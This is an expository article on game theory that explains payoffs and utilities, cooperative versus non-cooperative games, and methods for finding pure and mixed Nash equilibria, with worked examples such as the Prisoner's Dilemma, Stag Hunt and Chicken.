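# Nash equilibrium and Pareto efficiency in cooperative and non-cooperative games

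## Players, strategies, payoffs and utilities

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each decision-maker's outcome depends on the others' choices. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the subject its first general form in 1944, and researchers now apply it to price wars, arms races, auctions, animal behaviour and moral philosophy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* contrasts it with decision theory, which treats outcomes as "moves of nature". A farmer deciding when to sow can look up how often it rains in April, but a firm setting a price has to predict the choice of a rival that is also trying to predict the firm's.

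Game theorists ask whether the outcome of a game is stable and, separately, whether it is wasteful. A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a list of strategies, one for each player, from which no player would gain by changing strategy alone. An outcome is Pareto efficient, after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, if no other feasible outcome would leave someone better off and nobody worse off. A stable outcome need not be efficient, and the standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma.

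In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, police are holding two people who committed an armed robbery together, but can prove only that they stole the getaway car, which carries two years in prison. The chief inspector makes each prisoner the same offer. If only one confesses, that prisoner goes free and the other serves ten years. If both confess, each serves five years. If neither confesses, each serves two.

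Confessing cuts either prisoner's sentence from ten years to five if the other confesses, and from two years to nothing if the other stays silent. Confessing is better either way, so both confess and serve five years. The outcome is stable because neither could have done better by acting differently alone, but both would have served only two years if both had stayed silent.

In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this kind a hundred times. Albert Tucker later supplied the prison story. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Flood and Dresher seem to have thought they had a counterexample to the idea that Nash equilibria are the natural "solutions" of games.

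### What an analyst has to write down

Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, defined a finite game by its players, each player's finite set of pure strategies, and each player's payoff function, which assigns a number to every combination of pure strategies. For most purposes, an analyst also needs to record what each player knows when choosing.

A player is a decision-maker, such as a person, firm or country, whose choices affect the outcome and who has preferences over outcomes. The chief inspector is not a player because he has already made his offer and has no choices left.

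A pure strategy is a complete plan that fixes one action for every situation the player may face. When neither prisoner knows the other's choice, each has two pure strategies, "confess" and "stay silent". If the second prisoner learns what the first has done before she answers, she still has two actions but has four pure strategies: confess regardless, stay silent regardless, do whatever he did, or do the opposite. Her plan has to cover even the cases she does not expect to arise, because his choice may depend on what she would do in them.

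A strategy profile lists one strategy for each player. A game must specify every player's payoff in every profile, including profiles that nobody expects to occur. A game with two players and two strategies each has four profiles and eight payoffs, but one with ten players and two strategies each has 1,024 profiles and 10,240 payoffs.

Game theorists treat moves as simultaneous if each player chooses without knowing the other's choice, even if one chooses earlier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two businesses planning marketing campaigns, one of which may commit itself months before the other. A payoff table suits such cases. When one player sees another's move before choosing, a game tree, which branches at each choice, keeps information that a table omits, and several different trees can correspond to the same table.

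How much players know about each other can also vary. The usual assumption is that everyone knows everyone's payoffs, knows that the others are rational, knows that the others know this, and so on. The argument in the Prisoner's Dilemma is unusual because it requires each prisoner to know only his or her own payoffs.

### Four payoff tables

Game theorists illustrate their ideas with a handful of two-player games, and four of these cover a wide range of problems. In each table, one player picks the row and the other picks the column, neither seeing the other's choice. The row player's payoff comes first, and a higher number means an outcome the player likes better.

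**Prisoner's Dilemma.** To defect is to confess; to cooperate is to stay silent.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This game is a Prisoner's Dilemma because each player prefers defecting alone to mutual cooperation, mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and mutual defection to cooperating alone. Any other payoffs in the same order would also produce a Prisoner's Dilemma.

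**Stag Hunt.** Two hunters each go after a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or a hare, which one can catch alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Hare** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

A hunter who goes for hare gets a payoff of 8 if the other goes for stag and 7 if the other also goes for hare. So each wants the other to hunt stag, whatever he intends to do himself. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) reports an experiment using a game with the same ordering, in which the four outcomes were worth 1000, 900, 700 and 0 points.

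In **Chicken**, two drivers head towards each other, and each must either yield or dare the other to yield. The payoffs come from Aumann (1987), *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*.

| | Yield | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| **Dare** | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Daring alone gives a player the best payoff here, as defecting alone does in the Prisoner's Dilemma. But both players get their worst payoff if both dare, so a player who is sure the other will dare prefers to yield.

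**Matching Pennies.** Each player lays down a coin. The row player wins if the faces match and the column player wins if they differ.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Heads** | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Tails** | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Whatever one player gains here the other loses, which leaves the two with nothing to agree about.

### What the numbers mean

If payoffs show only how a player ranks outcomes, only their order matters. A player who prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* can have payoffs of 3, 2 and 1, or of 7,326, 12.6 and −1,000,000. These payoffs are called ordinal utilities, and they are enough for the argument about the two prisoners. They are not enough when a player is unsure what the others will do, because the player then has to weigh a likely small gain against an unlikely large loss.

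The remedy, due to von Neumann and Morgenstern, is to look at how the player ranks gambles. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, gives a compact version. His Mr. Smith may know that he will get a Buick tomorrow, or a Cadillac, or that a coin toss will decide which. Nash calls all of these "anticipations", and makes five assumptions about them:

1. Of any two anticipations, the player can say which is better or that they are equally good.
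2. The rankings fit together: an anticipation that beats B also beats everything that B beats.
3. A gamble between equally good anticipations is just as good as either.
4. If B ranks somewhere between A and C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
5. If A and B are equally good, then swapping one for the other inside a gamble leaves the gamble equally good.

These imply that one can give each anticipation a number, its utility, such that better anticipations have higher numbers and the utility of a gamble is its expected utility, the average of its prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

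The fourth assumption gives a way to find the utilities. For a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the best outcome (defecting alone) can be assigned a utility of 1 and the worst (cooperating alone) a utility of 0. The utility of each other outcome is then the chance of the best, with the worst otherwise, that she would find exactly as good as that outcome. If the chance is 60 per cent for mutual cooperation and 20 per cent for mutual defection, their utilities are 0.6 and 0.2. Multiplying all four utilities by five gives 5, 3, 1 and 0, the numbers in the table. The 3 therefore means that this player would give up mutual cooperation for a 70 per cent chance of defecting alone, but not for a 50 per cent chance.

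The averaging then comes from the fifth assumption. If the same player is offered a coin toss between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, she can replace each prize with the gamble she finds equally good, which gives her a 40 per cent chance of the best outcome (half of 60 plus half of 20). That chance has a utility of 2 on the table's scale, the average of 3 and 1. This step requires that she care only about the final chances, not about how many stages of gambling lead to them. Within that limit, maximising expected utility describes a consistent pattern of choice, and nobody has to calculate anything to conform to it. The utilities also already reflect any dislike of risk. If someone prefers a sure $50 to an even chance of $100 or nothing, her utility for $50 is more than halfway up from her utility for nothing to her utility for $100.

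### Why payoffs of different players do not add up

The choice of 1 and 0 for the two end points was arbitrary. Nash notes that if *u* is a utility function for a player, so is *au* + *b* for any positive number *a* and any number *b*. Doubling the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs and adding 10 gives 20, 16, 12 and 10, which represent the same preferences. Mutual cooperation, now 16, is still exactly as good as a 60 per cent chance of 20 and a 40 per cent chance of 10. The Celsius and Fahrenheit temperature scales differ in the same way, in their zero point and in the size of a degree.

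Because each player's utilities can be rescaled separately, the outcome with the highest total payoff can depend on the choice of units. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two payoffs add up to 6 if both players cooperate, 5 if only one defects and 2 if both defect, so mutual cooperation appears to produce the most good in total. Multiplying the row player's payoffs by 10 and leaving the column player's unchanged does not alter either player's preferences. But the total for mutual cooperation becomes 33, while the total when the row player defects alone becomes 50.

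Any such rescaling preserves comparisons within one player's payoffs. The definitions of Nash equilibrium and Pareto efficiency use only these comparisons, so rescaling does not affect them. Adding payoffs across players requires a further assumption about how much one player's unit counts against another's, even if authors do not state it. A teaching chapter, *Nash Equilibria and Pareto Efficient Outcomes*, defines the "social welfare" of an outcome as the sum of the players' payoffs. This makes sense if, for example, the payoffs are profits in one currency and a dollar counts the same whoever gets it. Nash thought it was "unnecessarily restrictive" to assume that payoffs are comparable between players, even for games in which players can make enforceable deals.

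The label "zero-sum" for Matching Pennies depends on the units chosen for each player's payoffs. Tripling one player's payoffs makes the sums nonzero but leaves the players' interests just as opposed.

### Payoffs are not money, and not selfishness

A payoff is supposed to include everything the player cares about. Money can stand in for it when utility is roughly linear in money over the amounts at stake, which is Nash's condition, and when the player cares about nothing else that differs between the outcomes. Both conditions may hold closely enough when strangers play for small sums.

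Payoffs do not have to be selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two saints, one who wants to feed the children of Calcutta and another the children of Bogota. An aid agency will give the most if both nominate the same city, less if each nominates the other's city, and the least if each nominates her own. The saints are in a Prisoner's Dilemma even though neither wants anything for herself.

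Concern for the other player changes the game. Suppose the Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are in dollars, and each player values a dollar to the other at half a dollar to himself. Mutual cooperation is then worth 4.5 to each player, mutual defection 1.5, defecting alone 5 and cooperating alone 2.5. Defecting is still the best reply to a cooperator, but no longer to a defector. The payoffs are ordered as in Chicken, so two people who appear from the dollar amounts to be in a Prisoner's Dilemma are playing a different game. These payoffs already include each player's concern for the other, so arguing that kindness would also lead them to cooperate counts the kindness twice.

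Scholars disagree about how to determine a player's real payoffs. Many economists follow Paul Samuelson, who in 1938 redefined utility purely in terms of behaviour, as whatever an agent consistently acts to make more probable. This definition has the advantage of covering bees and firms as well as people. Lehtinen (2011), in *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory*, argues that it does not carry over to games. He considers it conceptually impossible for choices to define payoffs in games, and misleading to suggest that an experimental procedure could uncover them. The Stag Hunt illustrates one difficulty. The outcome depends on both players, so a hunter who goes for hare may prefer stag but doubt that his partner will turn up, in which case his choice reflects his beliefs as well as his preferences.

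### Mixed strategies and expected payoffs

A player can also choose at random. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over a player's pure strategies, which assigns each one a non-negative number so that the numbers add up to 1. For example, a fugitive may have to cross one of three equally safe bridges while a pursuer waits at one of them. If the fugitive reasons his way to a particular bridge, the pursuer can follow the same reasoning, but the pursuer can't predict the choice if the fugitive rolls a die.

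The payoff from mixed strategies is the average of the payoffs from each profile, weighted by the chance of that profile. That chance is the product of the probabilities with which the players choose their strategies in the profile. In Chicken, for example, the row player might yield with probability 1/2 and the column player with probability 3/4.

| Profile (row, column) | Probability | Row player's payoff | Product |
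|---|---|---|---|
| Yield, yield | 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 | 6 | 2.25 |
| Yield, dare | 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 | 2 | 0.25 |
| Dare, yield | 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8 | 7 | 2.625 |
| Dare, dare | 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8 | 0 | 0 |

The row player's expected payoff is the sum of the last column, 5.125. The column player's expected payoff, calculated the same way, is 3.875. Expected payoffs depend on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. If the row player's 7 were 100, the ranking of the four outcomes would be the same, but the row player's expected payoff would be 40.

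Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the players randomise independently. Two drivers who watch the same traffic light can each have an even chance of yielding and still ensure that exactly one of them yields every time, which they could not do with independent mixed strategies.

In Aumann's interpretation of mixed strategies, each player always picks a definite pure strategy, and the probabilities describe how uncertain the other players are about that pick. This avoids an objection many readers have, which is to the idea of people rolling dice over serious decisions. The arithmetic is the same as if the players did randomize.

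### Badly drawn tables

Most mistakes in applying game theory occur in specifying the players, strategies and payoffs, before anyone solves the game. If the payoff table misrepresents the situation, even a flawless analysis of it won't answer the original question.

The most common mistake is probably to treat money as the payoffs. In *Testing game theory*, Weibull (2000) uses the term "game protocol" for a set of rules together with its material consequences, and says that a protocol becomes a game only when the players' preferences are added. His example is a small ultimatum bargain. A proposer can either split a sum evenly or propose to keep 90 per cent, in which case a responder accepts or rejects, and rejection leaves both with nothing. Each player can rank the three possible outcomes in six ways (ignoring ties), so the one protocol is compatible with 36 different games. An analyst who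 uses the money as payoffs will conclude that the responder accepts 10 per cent, since it is more than nothing, and that the proposer, foreseeing this, offers no more. But if the responder would rather both got nothing, a proposer who knows this will split the sum evenly, as the theory predicts when applied to the correct payoffs.

Weibull complains that experimenters often took such behaviour as evidence against game theory, when they had actually tested the theory together with a guess about preferences. He also warns against the quick repair of adding a term for fairness to each player's money. In experiments he cites, responders' willingness to reject an offer depended on what else the proposer could have offered, so two endings with the same division of money can differ in payoff.

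Leaving an option out of the model does as much damage. Suppose either player in a Prisoner's Dilemma can decline to deal, in which case both get 2.

| | Cooperate | Defect | Stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 2, 2 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 | 2, 2 |
| **Stay out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Defecting is no longer the best choice regardless of what the other player does, because staying out against a defector yields 2 instead of 1. Mutual defection therefore stops being an equilibrium, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out in its treatment of this "optional" version. An analyst who left out the third row and column, perhaps because nobody had used that option lately, would have confidently predicted mutual defection.

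Leaving affected people out of a game distorts judgements of efficiency in particular. *Nash Equilibria and Pareto Efficient Outcomes* models firms that sell the same product at a price that falls as total output rises. With three firms, a production cost of 2 per unit and a price equal to 10 minus total output, independent competition brings the price to 4 and total profit to 12. If the firms restrict output together, the price rises to 6 and total profit to 16. Judged by the firms' payoffs alone, the cartel is an improvement, but those payoffs leave out the customers, who pay 50% more.

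An analyst can also be wrong about when a game begins and ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people in a Prisoner's Dilemma that the experimenter intends to be played once tend at first to treat it as one round of a longer relationship, because repeated games are the kind they meet in daily life. The encyclopedia recommends that the analyst suspect the description of the payoffs, strategies or information when the players have stopped learning but their behaviour has not settled at an equilibrium.

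Revising the payoffs when players behave unexpectedly is sound, but an analyst who does so after every surprise can reconcile the theory with any behaviour. To prevent this, the analyst can collect evidence about payoffs separately from the behaviour the game is supposed to explain, for instance by asking people to rank the possible outcomes before they play, and then keep the payoffs fixed.

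## Deciding whether a game is cooperative or non-cooperative

A payoff table does not show whether the players can hold each other to a promise. The two prisoners may have sworn before the robbery that neither would talk. Their own incentives will still lead both to confess unless someone else can enforce the oath, in which case both will stay silent.

Game theorists call a game cooperative if the players can make binding agreements, meaning agreements enforced by something other than the players' own incentives. In a non-cooperative game, the only agreements that hold are self-enforcing ones, which each player wants to keep if the others do. According to the background paper for the economics Nobel Prize (2005), cooperative theory starts with the binding agreements the players could make and how the players rank them, while non-cooperative theory starts with each player's strategies.

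### How the line moved from talking to enforcement

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's best results concerned games in which two players have exactly opposed interests, such as Matching Pennies. In these games, a player can choose the strategy with the best worst case without guessing what the other will do. This argument did not extend to other games. Giocoli (2004) explains in *Nash Equilibrium* that they therefore tried to recast every other game as a contest between two opposed coalitions, or groups of players who agree on joint action. A coalition can stand in for a single player only if its members stay together, so they had to assume that agreements would hold. Half of their 1944 book deals with coalitions, side payments and binding agreements, as Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994) recall in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*.

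Myerson (1999), in *Nash Equilibrium and the History of Economic Theory*, finds an inconsistency in von Neumann's work. Von Neumann argued in 1928 that each player can choose a strategy independently of the others, because a strategy is a complete plan, but he then let players coordinate their strategies in games with three or more players. Nobody before Nash seems to have noticed the inconsistency.

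Nash returned to independent choice in his 1951 theory, which assumed that each participant acts "without collaboration or communication with any of the others". In a cooperative game, the players could communicate and form coalitions that an umpire would enforce. The two kinds of game therefore differed in both communication and enforcement, so players who could communicate but had no umpire fitted neither description.

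Harsanyi (1966), in *A General Theory of Rational Behavior in Game Situations*, distinguished cooperative from non-cooperative games by enforceability alone. A game is cooperative if "commitments – agreements, promises, threats – are fully binding and enforceable" (as quoted by the blogger Colwell), and non-cooperative if they are not. At the 1994 seminar with Kuhn and colleagues, Harsanyi called Nash's ban on communication needlessly restrictive. He argued that talking will not really help players reach a cooperative outcome if they cannot make enforceable agreements.

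That is true of the Prisoner's Dilemma but not of every game. Two drivers in Chicken who can talk may agree that one will yield and the other will dare, and neither then gains by breaking the agreement. A better reason for Harsanyi's definition is that talk does not need a separate theory. As Nash suggested, an analyst can add messages to a game as further moves, which the players remain free to ignore. Enforcement removes the option of breaking an agreement, or at least penalizes it. The definition also covers the many real cases in which people negotiate at length but nobody can enforce the result. Later theorists, including Van Damme (2002) in *Strategic Equilibrium*, also use enforcement to separate cooperative from non-cooperative games.

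Harsanyi's definition of a cooperative game requires threats to be binding, as well as promises. Carrying out a threat usually hurts the person who made it, so Nash's theory of bargaining with threats needs an umpire to make players carry out their threats. Real institutions seldom do this. A court may hold a supplier to a delivery contract, but it will not force a union to go on a strike that it threatened and now regrets. A case can therefore meet the definition for promises but not for threats.

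A game is cooperative if the players can make binding agreements, though the names misleadingly suggest friendly and hostile behaviour. Two companies that detest each other are in a cooperative game when they negotiate a legally binding settlement, while flatmates who get on well and share the cleaning on trust are in a non-cooperative one. Players in a non-cooperative game may cooperate, but their cooperation has to be self-enforcing (glossary entry *Non-Cooperative Game*, 2005). Brandenburger and Stuart (2004), in *Biform Games*, call the standard terms "perhaps unfortunate" because cooperative theory is also a way to study competition.

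### The Prisoner's Dilemma with and without a contract

Suppose the players in the Prisoner's Dilemma can talk freely but cannot make binding agreements. Each may promise to cooperate and may believe the other's promise, but the promises don't change the payoffs, so both defect and get a payoff of 1.

Now suppose the players can sign a contract that a court will enforce at no cost. They could agree that both will cooperate, that the row player may defect while the column player cooperates, or that a lottery will decide between these two outcomes.

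| Contract | Row player | Column player |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 3 |
| A coin toss decides whether both cooperate or only the column player does | 4 | 1.5 |
| Both cooperate with probability 1/3; otherwise only the column player does | 4.33 | 1 |
| No contract | 1 | 1 |

The column player would rather sign the second contract than have none, since 1.5 is more than 1. She would be indifferent between the third and no contract. By symmetry, lotteries that favour her could give her as much as 4.33 and leave the row player with 1. All these contracts are Pareto efficient, because any change that gave one player more would give the other less.

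The players will not reach an efficient outcome without a contract. If they can sign one, they have every reason to reach an efficient outcome, because they could replace any inefficient contract with another that both prefer. The analyst then has to work out which efficient outcome they will choose and what each player gets. The payoffs from mutual defection still matter because they are now the disagreement point, which is what the players get if they fail to agree. This limits what either player can demand.

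### Checking enforcement in a real case

An analyst can begin by finding out who, if anyone, would enforce an agreement, such as a court, a regulator or a common employer. Governments often have nobody above them who could do it. In *Award ceremony speech*, given for the 1994 economics prize, Mäler named trade wars and excessive pollution as international cases in which individually rational choices lead to collective irrationality. Courts in most countries will not enforce a price-fixing agreement between firms, so a cartel there is playing a non-cooperative game even if its members are on good terms.

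An enforcer may also enforce agreements about only some of the players' actions. An employer and a worker can write the wage and the hours into a contract, but they usually cannot specify how hard the worker tries or whether the employer reinvests the profits in the company. P2P Foundation's *Cooperative vs Non-Cooperative Games* uses this example to show that a single relationship can be cooperative in some respects and non-cooperative in others.

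Effort is hard to contract for because nobody can verify it, and poor detection weakens any contract. Suppose the contract in the Prisoner's Dilemma imposes a fine worth 3 units of payoff on anyone who defects. If the court detects every breach, defecting yields 2 instead of 5 against a cooperator and −2 instead of 1 against a defector, so cooperating is better in both cases.

If the court detects only half of all breaches, the expected fine is 1.5. Defecting then yields 3.5 against a cooperator, more than the 3 from cooperating, but −0.5 against a defector, less than the 0 from cooperating. These payoffs are ordered as in Chicken. With these numbers, an expected fine above 2 secures cooperation, one between 1 and 2 produces Chicken, and one below 1 leaves a Prisoner's Dilemma. Doubling a weak fine may therefore turn a Prisoner's Dilemma into Chicken without making both players cooperate.

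P2P Foundation's page defines a binding agreement as one that can be enforced at no cost, but few real contracts meet that condition. If securing mutual cooperation cost each player 2 or more units of payoff in legal fees, the contract would not be worth signing, because each gets 1 without it. When enforcement costs are small, the analyst can subtract them from the payoffs and still treat the game as cooperative.

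With three or more players, the analyst has to know whether some can sign a binding agreement without the rest. The three firms in the previous section each earn 4 if they compete. If all three merged, which is a legal way to bind them, they would earn 16 together, or 5.33 each. If only two merged, the merged firm and the third firm would each earn about 7.1. The two that merged would split their 7.1, getting about 3.6 each, which is less than they earned before. The third firm would keep all of its 7.1, so each firm would like the other two to merge without it. A contract that takes effect only if all three sign removes the temptation to stay out, because a firm that refuses goes back to earning 4.

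### Contracts that cover only some of the actions

Brandenburger and Stuart designed biform games for mixed cases, particularly in business. In the first stage, the players make moves that no contract covers, such as entering a market or building a factory. These moves determine how much there is to divide and how strong each player's position is in the second stage, when the players bargain and can make binding deals.

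In one of their examples, a supplier can provide an input to one of two firms, at a cost of $1. Consumers will pay $9 for firm 1's product and $3 for firm 2's. Selling to firm 1 creates the most value, $8 after the supplier's cost. Because firm 2 would pay up to $3 for the input, the supplier can get at least $3 from firm 1 and is sure of $2 after its cost. It has to bargain with firm 1 over the other $6.

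Before any bargaining, the supplier can spend $1 on a campaign that puts its logo on the firms' products. The logo raises what consumers will pay for firm 2's product to $7 but doesn't change what they will pay for firm 1's. The supplier still sells to firm 1 but can now get at least $7 for the input. After its costs, including the campaign, it is sure of $5, and only $2 is left to bargain over. If it expects to win half of the amount left to bargain over in each case, it expects to make $5 without the campaign and $6 with it. Brandenburger and Stuart compare this to the "Intel Inside" campaign, in which Intel reimbursed computer makers for part of their advertising if they used its logo.

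The campaign is wasteful because it costs $1 and adds nothing to the value of the sale. It happens because the supplier and firm 1 can make a binding deal over the input but not over the campaign itself. Firm 1 expects $3 without the campaign and $1 with it. If firm 1 could pay the supplier $1.50 in advance not to run the campaign, both would be better off.

The supplier's choice also depends on how well it expects to bargain, which Brandenburger and Stuart represent by a "confidence index" between 0 and 1 for each player. A supplier that expected to win more than three quarters of the open sum would not run the campaign, because the campaign would shrink that sum.

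Their other introductory example has two firms that can each make two units of a product at no cost, and three buyers who want one unit each. The buyers will pay $4 for the current version and $7 for a new one, which costs a firm $5 to develop. If both firms sell the same version, they have four units for three buyers, and competition drives their earnings to zero before development costs. A firm that innovates alone earns $3 on each of its two units, the extra amount buyers will pay for the new version, and keeps $1 after paying for development. Working out the bargaining for each pair of choices gives an ordinary payoff table for the first stage, in dollars.

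| | Current version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| **Current version** | 0, 0 | 0, 1 |
| **New version** | 1, 0 | −5, −5 |

Each firm wants to innovate only if the other does not. The total value, including the buyers' gains, is $13 if one firm innovates, $12 if neither does and $11 if both do. The firms can therefore reach the efficient outcome without a contract over innovation, but they may both innovate, each thinking that the other won't, and lose $5 each.

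### Whether every game is really non-cooperative

Nash thought an analyst could do without a separate theory of cooperative games by treating the steps of a negotiation, such as making or rejecting an offer, as moves in a larger non-cooperative game. The equilibria of that game show what the agreement will be. Harsanyi and Selten, in *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, hold that any cooperative game can be remodelled in this way. Enforcement then becomes one of the rules. The Prisoner's Dilemma with a fine is an example, because the payoffs include the court's response to a breach and each player chooses alone.

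Myerson supports Nash's approach with a case that reviewers of the 1944 book discussed. A seller has one valuable object and two possible buyers. One buyer is willing to pay more, and the other knows more about the prices of similar objects. Richard Stone, reviewing the book in 1948, followed its method and asked which coalitions might form, which left the difference in information out of the analysis. The difference becomes central if the buyers meet to arrange their bids and the analyst models what each chooses to say. The better-informed buyer may try to mislead the other about the object's value, and the other should allow for that. An analyst who assumes that the two will reach an efficient agreement ignores this problem.

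Nash's approach is hard to apply because the analyst often does not know how the players will negotiate, and the answer can depend on it. Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma with an enforceable contract, the row player drafts the terms and the column player can only sign or refuse. She will sign any contract that gives her more than 1, so he can get almost 4.33. If she drafts the terms, the payoffs are reversed. The court, the strategies and the original payoffs are the same in both versions, so an analyst who guesses wrongly who drafts the terms will get a precise but wrong answer.

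Brandenburger and Stuart leave the procedure out of their second stage for this reason. Nobody in it can set a price or make a take-it-or-leave-it offer, so a player's bargaining power comes only from what he or she contributes. They also argue that this is realistic for dealings between businesses, which often negotiate prices instead of posting them. But leaving out the procedure makes the answer less precise. Before the campaign, their theory predicts only that the supplier will get between $2 and $8.

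Modelling the negotiation move by move works better when written rules govern it, as in an auction, or when the players know different things. The cooperative model is better for a supplier and a distributor who haggle by phone for months. It gives only a wide range of outcomes, but a move-by-move model would give a single figure that depends on an order of offers the modeller invented. Even a fully specified procedure may not determine a single outcome. In Nash's model of bargaining, two players name their demands at the same time and get them if the demands are compatible. Every efficient pair of demands is an equilibrium, so Nash needed a further argument to select one.

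Nash wrote in 1951 that the task was to find a "suitable, and convincing" model of the negotiation. He was still working on it in 2008, when he explored a model in which a player cooperates by accepting the "agency" of another player or of an existing coalition (*The Agencies Method for Modeling Coalitions and Cooperation in Games*).

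## Finding the Nash equilibria in pure and mixed strategies

When nobody can enforce an agreement, the analyst has to find the strategy profiles that hold without enforcement. These are the Nash equilibria. Let *s* be a strategy profile and *u*ᵢ(*s*) player *i*'s expected payoff from it. Let (*s*; *t*ᵢ) be the same profile except that player *i* has switched to the strategy *t*ᵢ. Then *s* is a Nash equilibrium if

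*u*ᵢ(*s*) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*s*; *t*ᵢ) for every player *i* and every strategy *t*ᵢ that player *i* could use.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can raise their payoff by changing only their own strategy, though a player may have another strategy that is exactly as good. If every such change would lower the payoff of the player who makes it, the equilibrium is strict.

Holt and Roth (2004), in *The Nash equilibrium*, describe the definition as an announcement test, which a set of strategies passes if no player would want to reconsider after all the players announced their strategies at once. They also apply it to a consultant who tells every player in a game what to do. Unless the advice is an equilibrium, at least one player would do better to ignore it when the others follow theirs.

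The strategies in a Nash equilibrium can be pure or mixed, but the analyst only needs to check switches to pure strategies. The payoff from a mixed strategy is an average of the payoffs from the pure strategies in it, so if no pure strategy beats a player's current payoff, no mixture of them does either.

To find the Nash equilibria of a game in a payoff table, the analyst first deletes strategies that no sensible player would use, then marks the best responses in what remains to find the pure equilibria, and finally looks for mixed ones.

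### Deleting strictly dominated strategies

One strategy strictly dominates another if it gives the player a higher payoff whatever the other players do. No player uses a strictly dominated strategy in a Nash equilibrium, even as part of a mixed strategy, because the player could do better by moving its probability to the strategy that dominates it.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting strictly dominates cooperating. Deleting "cooperate" for both players leaves only mutual defection, which is therefore the game's only equilibrium, pure or mixed. None of the other three games has a strictly dominated strategy.

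In larger games, it helps to repeat the elimination of dominated strategies because, as Nash pointed out, deleting some of one player's strategies may make it possible to delete some of another's. It also helps to check whether a mixed strategy dominates a pure one. Osborne (2004), in *Mixed Strategy Equilibrium*, gives an example in which only the row player's payoffs matter.

| | Left | Right |
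|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1 | 1 |
| **Middle** | 4 | 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0 | 3 |

Neither Middle nor Bottom dominates Top, since each does worse than Top in one column. But tossing a coin between Middle and Bottom yields 2 on average against Left and 1.5 against Right, so it dominates Top, which the analyst can delete.

### Marking best responses

To find the pure equilibria, the analyst marks the row player's highest payoff in each column and the column player's highest payoff in each row. A cell with both payoffs marked is an equilibrium. Here is Chicken with the marks in bold.

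| | Yield | Dare |
|---|---|---|
| **Yield** | 6, 6 | **2**, **7** |
| **Dare** | **7**, **2** | 0, 0 |

Chicken has two pure equilibria, in each of which one driver yields and the other does not. The Stag Hunt also has two, one where both players hunt stag and one where both hunt hare. Matching Pennies has no pure equilibrium, because in every cell one player would do better by turning over his coin.

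When a player's best payoffs tie, each of them gets a mark. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the option of staying out, a player whose partner stays out gets 2 whatever he does, so all three of his payoffs in that column get a mark. The table has three pure equilibria, one where both players stay out and two where one stays out and the other defects. Each player gets 2 in all three.

That game also shows why the analyst should delete only strictly dominated strategies. Defecting *weakly* dominates cooperating there, meaning it is never worse and is sometimes better. If the analyst deletes "cooperate", staying out weakly dominates defecting, and deleting "defect" as well loses two of the three equilibria. Osborne notes that every finite game has at least one equilibrium that uses no weakly dominated strategy, so an analyst who wants just one equilibrium can delete weakly dominated strategies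 too.

### The indifference rule

The rule for finding mixed equilibria comes from the condition in Nash's 1951 paper that a player in equilibrium uses a pure strategy only if it is optimal against the others' strategies. A player's expected payoff from a mix is a weighted average of the expected payoffs from the pure strategies in it. If one of those strategies gave a lower expected payoff than the best available strategy, the player would gain by shifting its probability to the best one. So in equilibrium, every pure strategy that a player uses with positive probability must give the same expected payoff, and no unused strategy may give more.

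In Chicken, let *q* be the probability that the column player yields. Yielding then gives the row player 6*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + 4*q*, and daring gives 7*q*. The row player will mix only if these are equal, which requires *q* = 2/3. The game is symmetric, so the row player must also yield with probability 2/3. Each player's expected payoff is 14/3, or about 4.67, and they crash with probability 1/9.

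In the Stag Hunt, let *q* be the probability that the other hunter hunts stag. Hunting stag gives 9*q*, and hunting hare gives 8*q* + 7(1 − *q*), which is 7 + *q*. These are equal when *q* = 7/8, and each hunter then expects 7.875. This value is useful even if hunters don't randomise, because a hunter does better by hunting stag only if he thinks the probability that his partner will do the same is above 7/8.

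In Matching Pennies, if the column player shows heads with probability *q*, the row player's expected payoff is 2*q* − 1 from heads and 1 − 2*q* from tails. These payoffs are equal when *q* = 1/2. Likewise, the column player's two expected payoffs are equal when the row player shows heads with probability 1/2.

| Game | Pure equilibria | Mixed equilibrium | Expected payoff to each when mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
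| Prisoner's Dilemma | Both defect | None | – |
| Stag Hunt | Both hunt stag; both hunt hare | Each hunts stag with probability 7/8 | 7.875 |
| Chicken | Row yields and column dares; row dares and column yields | Each yields with probability 2/3 | 4.67 |
| Matching Pennies | None | Each shows heads with probability 1/2 | 0 |

The list includes every equilibrium of these games. Each pure strategy has a single best response, so there is no equilibrium in which only one player mixes.

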